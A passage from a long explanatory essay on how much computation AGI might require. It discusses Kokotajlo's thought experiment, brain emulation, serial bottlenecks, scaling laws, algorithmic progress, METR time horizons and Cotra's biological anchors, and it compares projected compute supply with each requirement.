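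They would also have to design the world. Kokotajlo thinks its physics need not be accurate, and in the short story the programmers change the laws of physics to make them easier to compute and more favourable to intelligence. The world only has to be complex enough "in the right sort of ways". Simpler physics saves a great deal of computation, but nobody knows which kinds of complexity are needed, and finding out could require simulating many worlds that fail.

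Skunkworks applies the same kind of search to engineering. Kokotajlo's example is an antenna that a NASA spacecraft carried in the 2000s. A program generated designs, simulated each one, changed the best and tried again. A pair of the resulting antennas reached 93% efficiency, against 38% for a contractor's conventionally designed pair. Designing them took three person-months instead of five. Kokotajlo would make such simulations a million times more detailed and test 1,000 variations of each design over 1,000 generations, which together would use all 12 orders of magnitude.

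A reader who works in aerospace replied that engineers are often limited by a lack of good experimental data, for instance on how propellant sloshes in a tank without gravity. Simulating the wrong physics in finer detail still gives the wrong answer. Kokotajlo largely agreed that this could undermine the project. He argued that existing simulations are accurate enough to be useful and that better ones would be more so, but he wasn't sure they would be useful enough to transform the world. Skunkworks would also produce designs for antennas, rocket engines or perhaps nanomachines, which someone would still have to use to produce an AI.

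### Searching for a working brain

Neuromorph begins with a scan of a person's brain. Scans in 2020 were too coarse to show all the wiring, so the programmers fill in the rest randomly but in biologically plausible ways. They simulate every neuron with the Hodgkin–Huxley model, at about 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain, and run it for a simulated year. Kokotajlo expects the result to be gibberish at first, so he would run 100,000 versions for a year each, improve on the best, and repeat the process for 100,000 generations. He allows 10^25 FLOP per brain, for a total of 10^35 FLOP.

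Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, replied that if this worked for people, someone should already have done it for worms. Researchers have known the wiring of the best-studied nematode for decades. Running 100 generations of 100 worms for a simulated day each would take

302 neurons × 1.2 × 10^6 FLOP/s × 86,400 seconds × 10,000 runs ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP

Shah estimated that the computation would cost about $3, which would be about 50 cents at 2026 rental prices. Kokotajlo answered that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron, because their genes can specify each of their 302 neurons individually, whereas the human genome is far too small to do that for billions. He guessed that they might be 1,000 times harder. That would raise the cost to only $3,000, so the price of computation can't explain why nobody had convincingly simulated a worm.

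Shah thought the more likely obstacle was that the project leaves too much unspecified, such as how the neurons connect to each other and how signals from the outside world reach them. A programmer who picks one answer to each question will probably get gibberish, and trying every combination would soon exhaust the available computing power. Twenty yes-or-no choices give about a million combinations, and 40 give about a trillion.

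Research on the fruit fly has since shown how much work it takes to answer such questions by measurement. In September 2026, researchers from the Janelia research campus, the University of Cambridge and Google published a map of the 166,700 neurons in a male fly's nervous system. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) reports in *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* that the map took ten years and 44 person-years of checking by hand. Within two days of its publication, a graduate student had used GPT-6 Astra to connect the map to a virtual fly in the game Minecraft. Even with Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, simulating the cells of this nervous system would take about 2 × 10^11 FLOP/s, or 1/5,000 of one H100's peak.

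Other people soon had virtual flies playing music games and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody has uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find lacked a complete loop from the senses to movement, and the fly in the music game had learned only one song and relied little on what it saw.

*The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) shows how misleading such behaviour can be. Tuthill and his colleagues connected the wiring of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The fly walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs, because the trained network had learned to make it walk. A Neuromorph project could succeed in the same way, through the search alone, without any contribution from the scan. That might be good enough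 for someone who only wants an AGI, but the project would then be an ordinary search for a neural network, using neurons that take an unusual amount of computing to simulate.

Mapping a larger brain is mostly physical work and manual checking. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years, and that checking the map by hand would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's, and checking a map of it at the fly project's rate would take 23 million person-years. Cheap computing would reduce the checking, because AI already traces most of the neurons and better AI would leave fewer mistakes to correct, but the brain would still have to be sliced and imaged.

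A map also leaves out how the neurons behave. The online essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that about two million gigabytes could describe all 170 trillion synapses of a human brain, but notes that a perfect scan is useless without the rules for how neurons compute and change. Even recordings of living neurons often fit many different models equally well, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Researchers therefore also need to switch particular neurons on and off and watch how the others respond, which nobody can do to a whole human brain.

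### Why nobody can try every program

Someone who could supply none of these inputs might hope to try all 2^n programs of n bits instead. Lloyd's quantum limit gives one kilogram of matter at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Suppose that all the ordinary matter in the observable universe, about 10^53 kilograms, had computed at that rate since the Big Bang, 4.4 × 10^17 seconds ago, and that testing a program took a single operation:

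5.4 × 10^50 × 10^53 × 4.4 × 10^17 ≈ 2.4 × 10^121 ≈ 2^403

This would be enough to try every program of up to about 400 bits, or 50 characters of text, but a one-page program has perhaps 2,000 characters. Reversible computing doesn't help, since the limit applies to speed rather than heat. A real test would also take far more than one operation per program, because each candidate has to run long enough to show whether it is intelligent, and some would run forever without producing anything.

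Searching through possible moves in chess has the same problem on a smaller scale. One reader of Kokotajlo's post supposed that a chess program searches 25 moves ahead and has ten moves to consider at each turn. With a trillion times more computing power, it could search 37 moves ahead. Another reader replied that the program can rule out most moves early, which leaves about two to consider at each turn. The extra computing power would then let it search about 40 moves further instead of 12, more than tripling the gain.

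Practical searches through programs therefore start from designs that already work reasonably well and make small changes. David Krueger, an AI researcher, suggested using the fairy's computing power to search for better learning algorithms, which could then train better AIs. He argued that algorithms found this way would eventually outperform those designed by people, as the features that neural networks learn for recognising images already do. The search would need to score each algorithm on a varied set of learning tasks. If the tasks were too narrow, the search would produce an algorithm that learns only those tasks quickly.

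### Work that has to be done in order

A total in FLOP does not show how much of the work can be done at the same time. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. Many easy puzzles may take as much computation as one hard puzzle, but a thousand processors can divide the easy ones between them. In the hard puzzle, each number depends on those before it, so most of the processors would be idle. If 1% of a job must be done in order, adding processors cannot make it more than 100 times faster.

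Kokotajlo's fairy avoids the problem by speeding up every step, which real hardware would not do. Each processor in Drexler's nanocomputer executes about 10^9 instructions a second, and an H100's clock is slightly faster than that. Nearly all the advantage of nanocomputers comes from running more processors in a given space and on a given power supply.

Training a neural network is partly sequential, because the computer must adjust the parameters after each batch of examples before it can process the next. Larger batches mean fewer adjustments, but beyond a certain size the extra examples add little. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* considers a model with 120 layers and batches of 4 million tokens. The chips must exchange results four times per layer for each batch, and each exchange takes at least 9 microseconds, so a batch takes at least 4.3 milliseconds.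 If the model is trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the largest one that can finish in three months has about 400 trillion parameters and takes 2 × 10^31 FLOP, however many chips the developer owns.

Developers could get past this "latency wall" with faster connections, fewer layers or larger batches. Epoch AI thinks larger batches are the most promising, and with batches of 60 million tokens it puts the limit at roughly 10^32 FLOP. Applying the 4-million-token figures to two of Kokotajlo's projects, and allowing one 9-microsecond exchange for each step of a simulated brain, gives these minimum times:

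| Work | Steps in order | Least time per step | Least total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-7 on 10^17 tokens | 2.5 × 10^10 batches | 4.3 milliseconds | 3.4 years |
| Evolving the bureaucracies | 5 × 10^12 calls | 2.2 milliseconds | 340 years |
| Neuromorph | 3 × 10^16 steps of 0.1 milliseconds | 9 microseconds | 9,000 years |

The times for the bureaucracies and Neuromorph assume that each call or time step has to wait for the previous one. Running more candidates for fewer generations could shorten both times, as could judging each candidate sooner, if people knew how. Simulating a billion years of evolution would take much longer. It would require 3 × 10^20 steps of 0.1 simulated milliseconds each, which would take 10,000 years even if a machine completed one every nanosecond.

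Liu and colleagues argue that simulating physical systems is sequential in general, because the only reliable way to find a later state is to work through the earlier ones. They add that many particular cases may still have a parallel shortcut, either exact or accurate enough to use. An AI developer needs only one method that works, so their argument doesn't rule out reaching AGI by brute force. But an estimate should include how many steps a method must take in order, as well as its total number of operations.

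### How much the five projects show

A reviewer of Kokotajlo's post found the question valuable but the examples unconvincing, because they describe how much computation would be used and leave readers to assume that the results would be impressive. Skunkworks, for instance, amounts to the claim that more computing power would be useful for engineering simulations. The reviewer also noted that anyone could run a smaller version of Amp's evolutionary search on GPT-3, with 1,600 bureaucracies and 1,600 generations, within GPT-3's training budget. Nobody has said what either 1,600 or 50,000 generations should produce, so if 1,600 seem too few, there is no obvious reason to think 50,000 are enough.

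The online essay *larger language models may disappoint you* argues that even if a language model would eventually become an AGI with enough data and computation, we still wouldn't know how large an increase would make it noticeably smarter. It could be one order of magnitude or a hundred.

Kokotajlo replied that he had left out the supporting arguments partly for lack of space and partly because he was uneasy about publishing designs for AGI. The arguments rest mainly on extending trends. Language models had improved steadily as they grew, and they had picked up abilities that nobody had trained them for. These trends are evidence for OmegaStar and Amp, but they provide very little evidence about Crystal Nights, Skunkworks or Neuromorph, for which nobody had comparable trends.

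He also listed ways in which 12 orders of magnitude might fall short. He gave about a 20% chance that the trends for language models would level off within the next six orders of magnitude, which would probably make Amp fail and perhaps OmegaStar too. He gave about a 10% chance that AI would be held back by having to learn important skills from feedback that takes months or years to arrive, as in Cotra's long-horizon anchor. He gave another 5% to unforeseen problems, including a shortage of data. Some people told him to assume that everything is harder than it looks, and others told him to defer more to academics and financial markets, but neither argument moved him much. He lowered his answer from 90% to 80%.

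Carlsmith's answer was 65%, and Kokotajlo read Cotra's forecast as implying about 50%. The estimates differ largely because people disagree about how independent the five projects' chances of success are. Kokotajlo at one point gave a 15% chance that Crystal Nights and OmegaStar would both fail if the trends levelled off, and an independent 30% chance that the others would all fail, which puts the chance of all five failing below 5%. But most of the projects need a way to recognise progress towards general intelligence, and if people can't provide one, those projects will tend to fail together. The shortage of data also looks more serious than his 5% implies, given Epoch AI's later estimates.

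The scenario also gives every AI researcher in the world five years to experiment with the new machines, discard what fails and build on what works. They might well learn how to choose the data, tests and simulated worlds, and the extra computing power would let them learn much faster. Kokotajlo's 80% is therefore a forecast for computing power combined with five years of research, and the chance should be lower without the researchers.

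## What larger training runs have shown

The best available evidence on what extra computing power can achieve comes from AI companies, which have carried out part of Kokotajlo's thought experiment. Since 2020 the largest training runs have grown by about three and a half of the twelve orders of magnitude he imagined, and researchers have had six years to learn how to use the increase.

### From GPT-3 to the runs of 2026

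GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The table compares GPT-3 with later models, using the 2026 rental price for all of them.

| Model | Year | Training FLOP | Multiple of GPT-3 | Cost at 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 1 | $540,000 |
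| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 60 | $35 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 120 | $65 million |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 1,600 | $860 million |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | perhaps 10^27 | 3,000 | $1.7 billion |

The last row is an informal outside guess based on the number of chips Anthropic had. Epoch AI warns that it has little data on the training of closed models since early 2025. The guess is plausible, since a quarter of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could do 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in three months. Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, the largest runs grew a little over fourfold a year, and Epoch AI estimates the general trend at four- to fivefold. On that trend, the largest run at the end of 2026 would be about 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

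Newer runs also include a different kind of training. GPT-3 learned only by predicting text. xAI indicated that about half of Grok 4's computation went into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

### What scaling laws predict

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so the error is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%. The model's loss is its average error over a large body of text.

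A scaling law relates the loss to the size of the model and the amount of data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted this formula to the results:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, since the preceding text doesn't fully determine which of several reasonable words a writer will choose next. Hoffmann and colleagues found that about 20 tokens per parameter works best for a given amount of computation.

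On GPT-3's budget, that rule gives a model with 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens:

1.69 + 0.093 + 0.178 = 1.961

With ten times the computation, both numbers can rise by a factor of √10, to 162 billion parameters and 3.2 trillion tokens:

1.69 + 0.063 + 0.129 = 1.882

This tenfold increase raises the probability that the model typically gives to the correct token from 14.1% to 15.2%. It cuts the removable part of the loss by 29%, and each further tenfold increase removes a similar share of what is left. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula, and its constants make the gain from this tenfold increase about a quarter smaller.

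It is hard to tell from a model's loss what it will be able to do. Brown, Mann and colleagues introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) and also trained a version with 13 billion parameters on the same amount of text. The full model took 13 times as much computation, yet the formula puts its loss only 4% lower. The smaller model added two-digit numbers correctly about half the time, while the full model almost never made a mistake.

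One reason is that the loss is an average. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a difficult piece of reasoning, and the probability a model gives those tokens rises from 1% to 50%. The loss falls by only 0.0004, although the model has gained a valuable ability. Small improvements in accuracy per step also compound over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 100-step task in 0.6% of attempts, but at 99.9% per step it finishes 90% of them.

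### Hardware and better methods

GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, and the formula puts its loss at 2.00. By the same formula, a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter can reach that loss with 39% of the operations, so changing the balance between parameters and tokens had the same effect as using 2.6 times as much hardware. This is an example of algorithmic progress, in which better methods reach the same result with fewer operations.

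*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold saving each year. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei guessed that the yearly saving was about fourfold.

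Because gains from hardware and methods multiply, we can compare their shares by taking logarithms. If training runs grow 4.5-fold a year and methods improve 2.8-fold, the share that comes from more computing is

log 4.5 ÷ (log 4.5 + log 2.8) ≈ 59%

Amodei's figure lowers it to 52%. Either way, hardware and methods have contributed roughly equally.

This calculation assumes that a better method saves the same fraction of computation at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that this is often false. The paper tried to account for the 22,000-fold saving that the earlier estimate implied for 2012 to 2023. Experiments that removed improvements one at a time from small models explained less than a factor of 10, and improvements known from other work added less than another factor of 10. Most of the rest came from replacing an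 older kind of network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation, so someone with the hardware of 2012 would have gained far less from it.

Finding better methods also takes hardware. Hoffmann and colleagues had to train hundreds of models to find the right balance, and a developer can't be sure an idea will work in a run of 10^26 FLOP without testing it at a fairly large scale. If computing power had stopped growing in 2020, algorithmic progress would probably have slowed as well, so the 41% to 48% credited to methods is partly due to earlier growth in hardware.

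Anthropic calls such savings "compute multipliers". Amodei used the term in his 2025 essay, and it received more attention in November 2026, when the company showed investors a video before its first public sale of shares. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, published extracts from a transcript he made with software. In the section presented by co-founder Tom Brown, Anthropic defines its total effective compute as its physical capacity times its multipliers. If a model needs 100 units of computation, a fourfold multiplier lets the company train it with 25, or use all 100 to train a model that would otherwise have needed 400.

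The fourfold figure is only an example, and the extracts don't give the size of Anthropic's real multipliers. Anthropic also told investors that the multipliers "stack". Some will, but when two methods eliminate the same wasted work, their combined multiplier is smaller than the product of the two. Anthropic was selling shares, so it had an obvious reason to emphasise an advantage that outsiders can't measure.

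### More computation at run time

Since late 2024, developers have also had models do much more computation after training. A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Generating each token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so an answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes 100 times as much computation as one with 100.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures of ability over time. On three, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models, while the fourth showed no acceleration. Developers increased reinforcement learning and run-time computation within the same few months, so these data can't show how much each contributed.

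An operator can also run many copies at once. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem, at least one of 10,000 independent attempts will almost certainly succeed. If the chance is one in a million, the same number of attempts will produce a solution only about 1% of the time. The operator still needs a way to pick out a correct answer from thousands of wrong ones.

Mathematical results are easy to check because a computer can verify a proof. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to Live Science's report *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Together they worked for about 880,000 hours, or roughly a century. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer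 checked the proof.

The search may have taken surprisingly little computation. Suppose that each agent wrote 100 tokens a second, using a model that applies a trillion parameters to each token:

10^4 agents × 100 tokens/s × 2 × 10^12 FLOP × 3.2 × 10^5 s ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP

This is twice what GPT-3's training took, but less than a thousandth of a 10^27 FLOP training run. Even if the assumptions are too low by a factor of 100, training the model probably took far more computation than solving the problem did.

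The agents' search was guided by what their model had learned from an enormous amount of human mathematics. The origin of their method is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted it after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people had already done an important part of the search by deciding where to look.

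### How long a task models can complete

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on most of the tasks, then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because many workers could divide them up.

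Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. METR's original estimate for GPT-3 was about nine seconds, so the horizon has become roughly 10,000 times longer while the largest training runs have become about 3,000 times larger. The return on extra computing looks much smaller when measured by the removable part of the loss, which falls only as about C^−0.15, where C is the computation used in training.

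The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blog post by ErnestScribbler, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3.

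Most of the tasks involve software and have clear instructions and answers that a computer can score. Models are weaker when success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI models, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

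The gap between tests and ordinary work may be large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style estimates with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their own staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. We should expect some difference, because METR times people who are new to a project, who take longer than a company's own experts. But a factor of 33 is five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at METR's rate, and Naam finds the gap is growing.

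### AI as a source of better methods

AI models now do part of the research that produces new models. METR staff spent eleven weeks studying this at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration.

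The evidence has serious gaps. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have begun large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. METR accepts that AI probably mattered less than other causes in late 2025. On both accounts, most of the recent acceleration came from better methods, not from a sudden increase in the size of training runs.

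Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the study, calculated how much AI must be helping. Suppose training compute and compute multipliers each normally provide half of all progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the multipliers have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since ½ + 3 × ½ = 2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a range of two to three. She then assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

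research output = √(labour × experiments)

Without more experiments, researchers would need four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because good ideas get harder to find, and Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve. These estimates depend heavily on the formula used. If output grew only as the cube root of labour, a threefold improvement would take 27 times as much labour.

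The same formula shows how a shortage of computing power could slow research even if AI labour were nearly free. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks a doubling in speed without such a slowdown rules out the strongest version of this worry. A shortage could still appear later, and some of the best methods may emerge only in larger training runs, as the transformer's history suggests. AI has not yet replaced researchers. METR (2026) was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

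### How earlier forecasts have done

Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast that language models would probably keep improving has held up so far. He gave a 20% chance that the trends would level off within six orders of magnitude. Training runs have grown by about three and a half orders of magnitude since GPT-3, or by between six and seven if better methods count as extra computation.

Cotra's 2020 forecast underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected the computation needed for a given result to halve every two or three years, but it has halved every eight months. After six years of progress at 2.8- to fourfold a year, a run of 10^27 FLOP would be equivalent to one of 5 × 10^29 to 4 × 10^30 FLOP using 2020 methods. This is within about 1.3 orders of magnitude of her short-horizon anchor of 10^31 FLOP, but far below her long-horizon anchor of 10^38. Models that learned from text and short problems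 can now do some tasks that take a person more than a day, which is evidence against the longest horizons, at least for software.

In January 2026 she predicted that METR's time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. By March she thought this much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to her original prediction, though METR had changed the tasks in the meantime. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis from earlier in the year, predicted that the tenfold annual growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computation. METR's latest rate shows no slowdown yet.

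Evidence is mixed on *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI soon automates AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the speed-up of research at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. He adds that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. According to Naam, however, the scenario's task lengths are more than 100 times those that OpenAI and Google see in their own work. Research at Anthropic may have sped up as much as the scenario assumed even though the company's models still can't do long, poorly defined jobs alone.

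### Whether this counts as brute force

GPT-3 can add, though nobody programmed it to. Its developers chose a design, an objective and a large collection of text, and the ability appeared when they used enough computation. They could not have explained how the trained network did it. Yudkowsky described something similar in 2008, when he wrote of programmers who find tricks that work but don't understand why.

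But about half of the later progress came from better methods, and people wrote nearly all the training text. This fits well with Hanson's 2008 objection that an AI would have to inherit much of what humans had already worked out. The training runs are therefore good evidence that huge amounts of computation can make up for a poor understanding of intelligence when human data and a simple objective are available, but very weak evidence about a search that starts from nothing, such as simulated evolution.

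Progress has also been fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. It has been slower where people must judge them, as they still must for general intelligence. The search for compute multipliers is easier to automate, because a computer can test in a trial run whether a new method lowers the loss. AI agents could therefore find better training methods largely by trial and error, using computation instead of insight.

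### Data, power and money

If training runs keep growing 4.5-fold a year, data could become a limit fairly soon. By Epoch AI's estimates, there is enough data for efficient runs of between 6 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Starting from 10^27 FLOP, runs would reach the lower figure in less than three years and the upper one in about eight. Reinforcement learning needs less text, but it needs many problems with reliable tests.

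Power is a more immediate constraint. The data centres OpenAI uses had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI uses 12 gigawatts as an example, which is the capacity of about eleven sites the size of New Carlisle.

The trend would reach 10^29 FLOP in about three years. Doing that much in three months at 40% utilisation takes

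10^29 FLOP ÷ (7.8 × 10^6 s × 0.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s) ≈ 32 million H100-equivalents

which is about as many as existed in the world in mid-2026. They would draw 51 gigawatts at New Carlisle's rate, or about 23 if chips became more efficient at the usual pace in the meantime. Renting them would cost $170 billion at 2026 prices, or nearly $80 billion if a dollar bought 30% more computation each year until then. That would be for one training run, and the developer would also need chips for experiments and for serving customers.

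The leading companies have been able to expand their computing power faster than the industry partly because they started with a small share of the world's chips. In an example from Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI together have 20% of the world's computing power, and theirs quadruples every year while the world total triples. Within five years they would have about 80%. After that they could grow only as fast as the industry. For them to keep quadrupling, the world's capital spending on AI would have to more than double every year, and even the recent 70% growth looks hard to sustain.

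Revenue has so far helped pay for the expansion. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue had hardly changed in two months, at about $50 billion.

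If spending on the largest runs stopped growing, developers could still make them bigger as computation became cheaper. A tenfold increase would then take more than eight years, compared with about 18 months on the recent trend.

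## Comparing supply with need, and judging the result

To compare the supply with the requirement, write both as powers of ten and subtract the exponents, which gives the gap in orders of magnitude. If all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 worked on one job for a year at 40% utilisation, they would do about 2.5 × 10^29 FLOP, or 10^29.4. The evolution anchor is 10^41 FLOP, so the supply is 11.6 orders of magnitude too small.

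Both figures are uncertain, and the answer should show that. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the supply has a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude and the evolution anchor one of three. (The true value falls within one standard deviation about two-thirds of the time.) If the errors are independent, the spread of the difference is

√(0.5² + 3²) ≈ 3.04

The shortfall is then 11.6 orders of magnitude, give or take 3. If the errors follow a bell curve, the supply has about a 1 in 15,000 chance of being enough. Against the lifetime figure of 10^24, give or take 2 orders of magnitude, the same chips have a surplus of 5.4 orders of magnitude and a 99.6% chance of being enough. The table adds three of Cotra's medians for transformative AI, each with an illustrative spread of 2 orders of magnitude. The last two columns show how long the supply would take to reach the middle estimate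 at two recent growth rates.

| Requirement | FLOP | Chance the supply is enough | Years at 2.5-fold | Years at 4.6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, unadjusted | 10^24 | 99.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 22% | 4 | 2.4 |
| Medium horizon | 10^34.5 | 0.7% | 13 | 8 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 1 in 66,000 | 22 | 13 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 1 in 15,000 | 29 | 17.5 |

The answer depends on which requirement is chosen, and more research on the supply would hardly help. Knowing the supply exactly would only reduce the spread in the evolution row from 3.04 to 3. The very small probabilities also deserve little trust. The long-horizon row needs a thousand times less computation than the evolution row, yet it has worse odds only because its assumed spread is narrower.

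The 99.6% is also not the chance of getting AGI, because the lifetime figure applies to a method that learns as efficiently as a child, and nobody has such a method. Single training runs have probably used about a thousand times the lifetime figure without producing AGI.

### Why the growth rates cannot simply be extended

The 4.6-fold rate applies to running AI agents, so the 2.5-fold rate is the better figure for producing an AI. At that rate, the estimate for the evolution anchor is 29 years.

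But most of that growth comes from higher spending. If AI investment starts at 1% of the world's output and grows by 70% a year, it will equal all of today's output in less than nine years. In that time, higher spending and cheaper chips would together add about three orders of magnitude. If spending then stayed level and chips became 30% more cost-effective each year, the remaining eight and a half orders of magnitude would take another 75 years, and silicon would probably reach its efficiency limit long before then.

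The short-horizon gap is much smaller, but closing it still requires 40 times as many H100-equivalents as existed at the end of 2025. If chips keep getting cheaper at the usual rate, buying that many in four years would cost about $14 trillion. This is just about possible if spending keeps rising as it has. But according to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), growth in computation will probably start to slow around 2029.

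### How Cotra weighted her anchors

Nobody knows which requirement is right, so Cotra gave each one a probability. Epoch AI lists her weights:

| Anchor | Weight |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% |
| Short horizon | 15% |
| Genome | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 30% |
| Long horizon | 20% |
| Evolution | 10% |
| More than any of these | 10% |

To find the chance that a given amount of computation is enough, one works out the chance under each anchor, multiplies it by the anchor's weight and adds the results. With her medians and the illustrative spreads above, a supply of 10^29.4 FLOP has about a 7% chance of being enough. Half of that comes from the lifetime anchor, even though it has the smallest weight. (This uses her adjusted lifetime median of 10^28.)

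Cotra explained how she chose the weights in an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*. She began with equal weights, then reduced those on the lifetime and genome anchors because both would need methods very unlike existing machine learning. She also reduced the probability of any amount of computation that was already cheap. She reasoned that if a transformative model cost a million dollars to train, somebody would very probably have trained one already, whereas at $30 billion it could easily not have happened yet.

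She called the weighting the most subjective part of the exercise, and most of her critics disputed the weights more than the anchors. Equal weights gave a similar median date but quite different chances for the next five or ten years. Likewise, in the illustrative numbers, giving all six anchors equal weight lowers the middle estimate from about 10^35.3 to 10^34 FLOP, a difference of only a few years' growth, but raises the chance that 10^29.4 FLOP is enough from 7% to 17%. The low anchors therefore matter most for judging whether AGI could arrive soon.

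### From a requirement to a date

To turn these totals into dates, Cotra forecast what the largest project could afford each year. Epoch AI summarises her assumptions as follows:

- The computation needed for a given result halves every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
- The price of computation halves every two and a half years, and levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude.
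- Spending on the largest run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's economic output.

Cotra estimated about an 8% chance that somebody could afford to train a transformative model by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050. She knew that data or regulation might delay such a model, but people might also find a cheaper route that her estimate left out.

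Her limit on how far prices can fall is more generous than it looks. She started from about 10^17 FLOP per dollar, so an improvement of six orders of magnitude would bring the figure to 10^23. That is nearly eight times what a dollar of electricity would buy on silicon at its estimated maximum energy efficiency. The later decades of the forecast therefore depend on much cheaper electricity or a different kind of hardware.

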